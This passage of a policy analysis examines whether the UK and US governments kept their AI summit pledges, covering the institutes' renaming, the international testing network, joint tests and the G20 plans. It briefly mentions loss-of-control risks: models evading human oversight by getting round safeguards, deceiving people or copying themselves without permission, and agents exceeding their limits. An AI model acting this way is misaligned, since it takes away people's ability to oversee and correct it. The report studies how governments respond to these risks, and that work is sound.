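Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which has the fullest account of loss of control. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it can "evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

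The sixth text is the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted at its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Institutes and government offices endorsed it themselves, hoping to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

The table gives the main clause in each text and what a government would have to do to break it.

| Text | Endorsed by | Main clause | What would break it |
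|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | "Resolve" to sustain cooperation on frontier risks | Ending that cooperation |
| Chair's statement on testing | Ten countries, the EU and developers | "Recognise" a role in outside testing; "plan" to fund it and share results | Leaving all testing to developers, or refusing to share any results |
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | "Support" creating or expanding institutes | Closing an institute and putting nothing in its place |
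| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same | "Shared intent" to take steps that "may include" joint tests | Working against other countries' testers |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | "Plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Refusing to share any |
| Network's mission statement | Bodies from nine countries and the EU | Launch a network on AI safety | Leaving it |

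By these standards, a government could halve its institute's budget, stop publishing and test for one danger instead of six without breaking any pledge. None of the six texts requires an institute to have "safety" in its name, so the renamings alone did not break a pledge.

Ministers made the pledges sound firmer than they were. After Seoul, the UK government announced that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", but in the text the nations stated only a "shared ambition" to develop one. People who followed the summits through press releases could reasonably have expected more than the governments had promised.

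The only item with a date was the Seoul ministers' plan to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. That summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. If this was a failure, all the governments at Seoul share it, and it came before either institute changed its name.

### The international network

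The network is the most concrete result of the pledges, and the American role in it has changed considerably. The US hosted the launch on 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had endorsed the founding statement at Seoul but were not members. Kenya got the last place instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

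The network's main practical work has been a series of joint tests, mostly to experiment with testing methods. Several institutes run the same tasks on the same models and then discuss why their results differ. The AI Security Institute dates the first two tests to November 2024 and February 2025. The US center, the UK institute and Singapore led the first, a trial run on an open model made by Meta. The second examined how to test models in different languages.

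The network's members published their third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). These are sensible subjects for a safety network, since an agent with access to a company's email can leak it.

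The cover of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists nine participants, which are all the members of the network except the United States. Japan's AI Safety Institute wrote that ten countries took part in the joint tests, which would include the US, but it was probably counting the whole network. The cover is better evidence because it names each participant.

The US was still part of the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the network's meeting that same month, held alongside a machine-learning conference in Vancouver. Work on the third test must have begun in the spring, when the US center had no permanent director and its future was uncertain. The US absence from the test may therefore reflect a shortage of staff more than a decision to stop cooperating.

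In December 2025 the US center hosted the members in San Diego, where the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) was the first to report the change. The next day the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained it as a "re-focus" that reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

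The new name describes the work well. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agree. They agree that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, read records of what the model did, and state how uncertain their results are. Testers should also allow for differences of language and culture, because safeguards that work in English may fail elsewhere.

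All of this would improve a test for biological weapons or for deception. But none of the eight points concerns which dangers to test for, and the members left open whether a test should start from a "risk model", an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm. One might have expected a group of safety institutes to settle that early, because testers can rigorously measure a model's score on a school mathematics exam without learning anything about whether the model is dangerous.

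The two governments also describe the network differently. The UK presents it as a way to build shared scientific understanding and public trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US center with founding the network and states that the center takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The other members can accept that while the network is discussing margins of error, but it would be harder if they had to agree on whether a particular American model was safe.

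Still, the US did at least keep its promise to build an international network. The Trump administration stayed in the network, hosted its December meeting and published the results on its own website, even though it had left the World Health Organization and other international bodies.

### Cooperation between the UK and the US

In April 2024 Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, also signed a memorandum committing the two governments' testers to develop a common approach and carry out at least one joint test. The testers did two before the end of that year, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They made no further joint work public until their report on Kimi K3 in July 2026, 19 months later.

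The two governments met the memorandum's target within months, and the silence that followed did not breach the memorandum. The reported White House request in September 2026 that American companies keep new models from the UK institute is more serious, because both governments had agreed at Seoul that cooperation should be based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity".

Burnham met Trump for the first time on 22 September, and they talked for longer than planned. Lawless (2026), in *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*, reported that Trump thought relations were better than under Burnham's predecessor. Politico published its story about the request two days later. Burnham had also announced a new partnership with the US on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian news report from Diena.lt. The two governments were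 evidently ready to cooperate on defending their power grids and hospitals, even though they disagreed over who could look at a new model first.

### Four undertakings, country by country

Together, the texts contain four pledges a government can be held to: keep a public testing body, test models before release, share methods and findings, and address the risks named at the summits. The table splits the last pledge in two because the UK treated loss of control and societal harms very differently.

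| Undertaking | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a public testing body | Kept | Kept |
| Test before release | Kept | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Share methods and findings | Kept | Narrowed |
| Address loss of control | Kept | Narrowed |
| Address societal harms | Narrowed | Narrowed |

The pledge in the first row is easy to assess because both bodies still exist and still test models. The UK institute has grown, and in November 2026 10 Downing Street announced another £500 million for a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, though most of the money may go to cyber defence. The US center is small for its workload, but the governments at Seoul did not agree on how large such bodies should be.

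The UK institute tested models before release as far as its access allowed. It could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic withheld the model. The US center has completed dozens of evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and now has agreements with five developers. It has published little about the evaluations, but the governments never promised to publish them.

The governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. The American record is weaker here because the US center still publishes its methods but has released no report on an American model since 2024. It may be passing results to allies in confidence, and the condition "where sharing can be done safely" gives it plenty of room to refuse. The description "narrowed" is based on what is visible, and would be too harsh if a private channel works well.

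The UK institute has tested for all three examples of loss of control that the Seoul ministers gave, and has moved a large share of its grant money to the subject. The US center lost its written instruction to test for autonomy in June 2025 and has published no autonomy test since. Its mark would be lower without its October 2026 guidance on agents that exceed their limits.

It is harder to judge whether the governments kept their pledges on societal harms, because they never defined the term. The UK institute still covers some of these harms, since it studies persuasion and flattery by chatbots, but ministers told it not to focus on bias. They answer that British regulators deal with bias. That is compatible with the Bletchley Declaration, which left open who should do so, but it is less convincing as a response to the chair's statement, which calls for tests of societal harms before release.

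The US center partly met the summit pledges by measuring Communist Party narratives in Chinese models, since disinformation was one of the risks named at Bletchley. But it looked for disinformation only in a rival country's models, and it has not reported on the subject since 2025.

At Bletchley the governments also planned to work towards shared testing standards "in due course". They have begun, but the pledge is too vague to assess because it set no deadline.

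### The refusal at Paris

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed the Paris summit's closing statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, ethical and safe, among other things. The UK and the US refused. Because the UK renamed its institute three days later, critics have often treated the refusal and the renaming as one decision.

The governments had different reasons. A British spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the statement but found it short on practical detail about global governance, and thought it did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. The US gave no comparable explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

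The British explanation may have been partly a cover for staying on good terms with Trump, as the legal commentary in Opinio Juris suggested. The UK's claim that the text was too weak to endorse is suspicious, because it had endorsed weaker phrases at Seoul. But ministers then gave the institute a name and remit built around national security, which fits the explanation.

Whatever the motive, the two governments did not break an earlier pledge by declining to sign a new one in Paris, and their existing commitments stayed as they were. At Bletchley they had resolved to keep talking and to sustain their cooperation through future summits, and both sent delegations to Paris. They had not agreed to endorse whatever each summit's host drafted, which would have let any later host rewrite their obligations.

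The two governments' refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration was good evidence of where US policy was heading. Four months later, Lutnick told the US center to resist foreign regulation, which is close to what Vance had argued in Paris. The refusal was a poor guide to British policy, since the UK institute's work on loss of control expanded afterwards.

### New Delhi and the G20

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, both governments joined dozens of others in endorsing a voluntary closing declaration that contained few specifics. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. A week earlier, NIST had written that the center would use the network's discussions at the summit to "advocate for U.S. interests". The UK attended as the network's coordinator. Its AI Security Institute planned to compare lessons with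 the other members, agree priorities for the next phase, and turn the eight points into more detailed guidance later in the year.

The US refused to sign at Paris in 2025 but endorsed the 2026 summit's statement. Both decisions were weak evidence of what the government was doing about testing. Nobody argues that the 2026 endorsement meant the US had taken up its earlier pledges again, so the 2025 refusal does not by itself show that it had abandoned them.

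The two governments are further apart on the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The US holds its presidency in 2026 and the UK takes over for 2027. On 1 September a White House official said the US would press other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Three weeks later Burnham promised to use the British presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with the UK as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico).

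By the end of November Burnham had named the agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four principles for it. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. The UK institute is to publish details of proposed standards before leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at a summit in November 2027.

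Most of this repeats what ministers from 27 countries, including the US, had already recognised at Seoul, which was the importance of human oversight, openness by developers and credible outside tests. Burnham wants to add detail, and perhaps obligation. Reaffirming principles that governments already hold would change little, and the hard part is getting them to agree on who checks a developer's claims and what happens if the checks fail.

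Trump has shown no interest in that. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV contrasted Burnham's plan with a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American position is still compatible with the letter of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments resolved to cooperate "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". A government can oppose new oversight bodies without breaking that pledge. The US would break it by also trying to stop the existing network from working, which it has not done.

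The British plan also has problems. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report from early December, describes officials finishing the four principles over the weekend before Burnham presented them to MPs. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what the UK wanted from the G20.

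Politico's sources expected no separate session on AI at Miami, where the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, thought Burnham might give a speech there, with detailed talks following in 2027. That timetable is slow, given that Burnham told MPs November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

Some in the British government have a more modest plan in two stages. The first is a set of technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second is a formal agreement on regulation, which the US, China or both would probably resist. Andrew Strait, who led the UK institute's work on societal resilience until August 2026, thought that fully developed standards alone would take years.

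If only the first stage succeeds, the UK will have produced something much like the pledges of 2023 and 2024, with better technical detail but the same dependence on goodwill. That would still be useful, because a standard that lists what a developer should have disclosed is harder to ignore than a promise to be "transparent".

### Break, continuity or narrowing

In 2023 the two governments planned to help each other test AI models, but in 2026 the US reportedly asked companies to keep models from British testers. That request is better evidence of broken promises than the institutes' new names, which critics usually cite first. It goes beyond a change of emphasis, and if it had become permanent, it could fairly have been called a breach of the Seoul Statement of Intent.

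But it seems to have lasted only weeks, and the US could argue that it wanted to go first and never meant to shut the British out. The joint report on Kimi K3 is even stronger evidence against this view, because the two bodies could hardly have produced it more than a year after Lutnick's announcement if the cooperation promised in 2023 had ended.

The case that the UK broke with its summit pledges is even weaker. Critics can point to the exclusion of bias, which contradicted what Sunak had said when he launched the institute. But he made that promise to the British public, and it was firmer than anything the UK told other governments.

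The opposite view is that little changed except the vocabulary. Its supporters can point out that both bodies survived changes of government and leadership and kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The US center signed up more developers than it had under Biden, and the network kept all of its members. Most of the activities resemble those of 2023.

The UK changed little more than its vocabulary, but the US went further. American ministers helped to name loss of control as a danger at the Seoul summit, and Lutnick left it off the center's list. If the US had changed only its vocabulary, it would have had good reason to put loss of control back on the list once AI agents had attacked real organisations in 2026.

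Narrowing describes the American record best. The US continued to carry out the parts of its pledges that serve national security and did less of the rest. It stayed in the network but did not take part in the third joint test. It kept testing American models but stopped publishing reports on them, and it continued to work on cyber and biological risks but dropped discrimination and privacy. None of these changes broke a pledge, but together they leave other countries with much less than they might have expected after the Seoul summit from the largest AI power.

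The UK did less than it had promised on bias but considerably more on keeping AI under human control, so "narrowing" describes its record poorly. The clearest counterexample is the UK institute's work on loss of control, a subject that grew from one of four test areas in 2023 into the reason the Prime Minister gave for seeking a global agreement.
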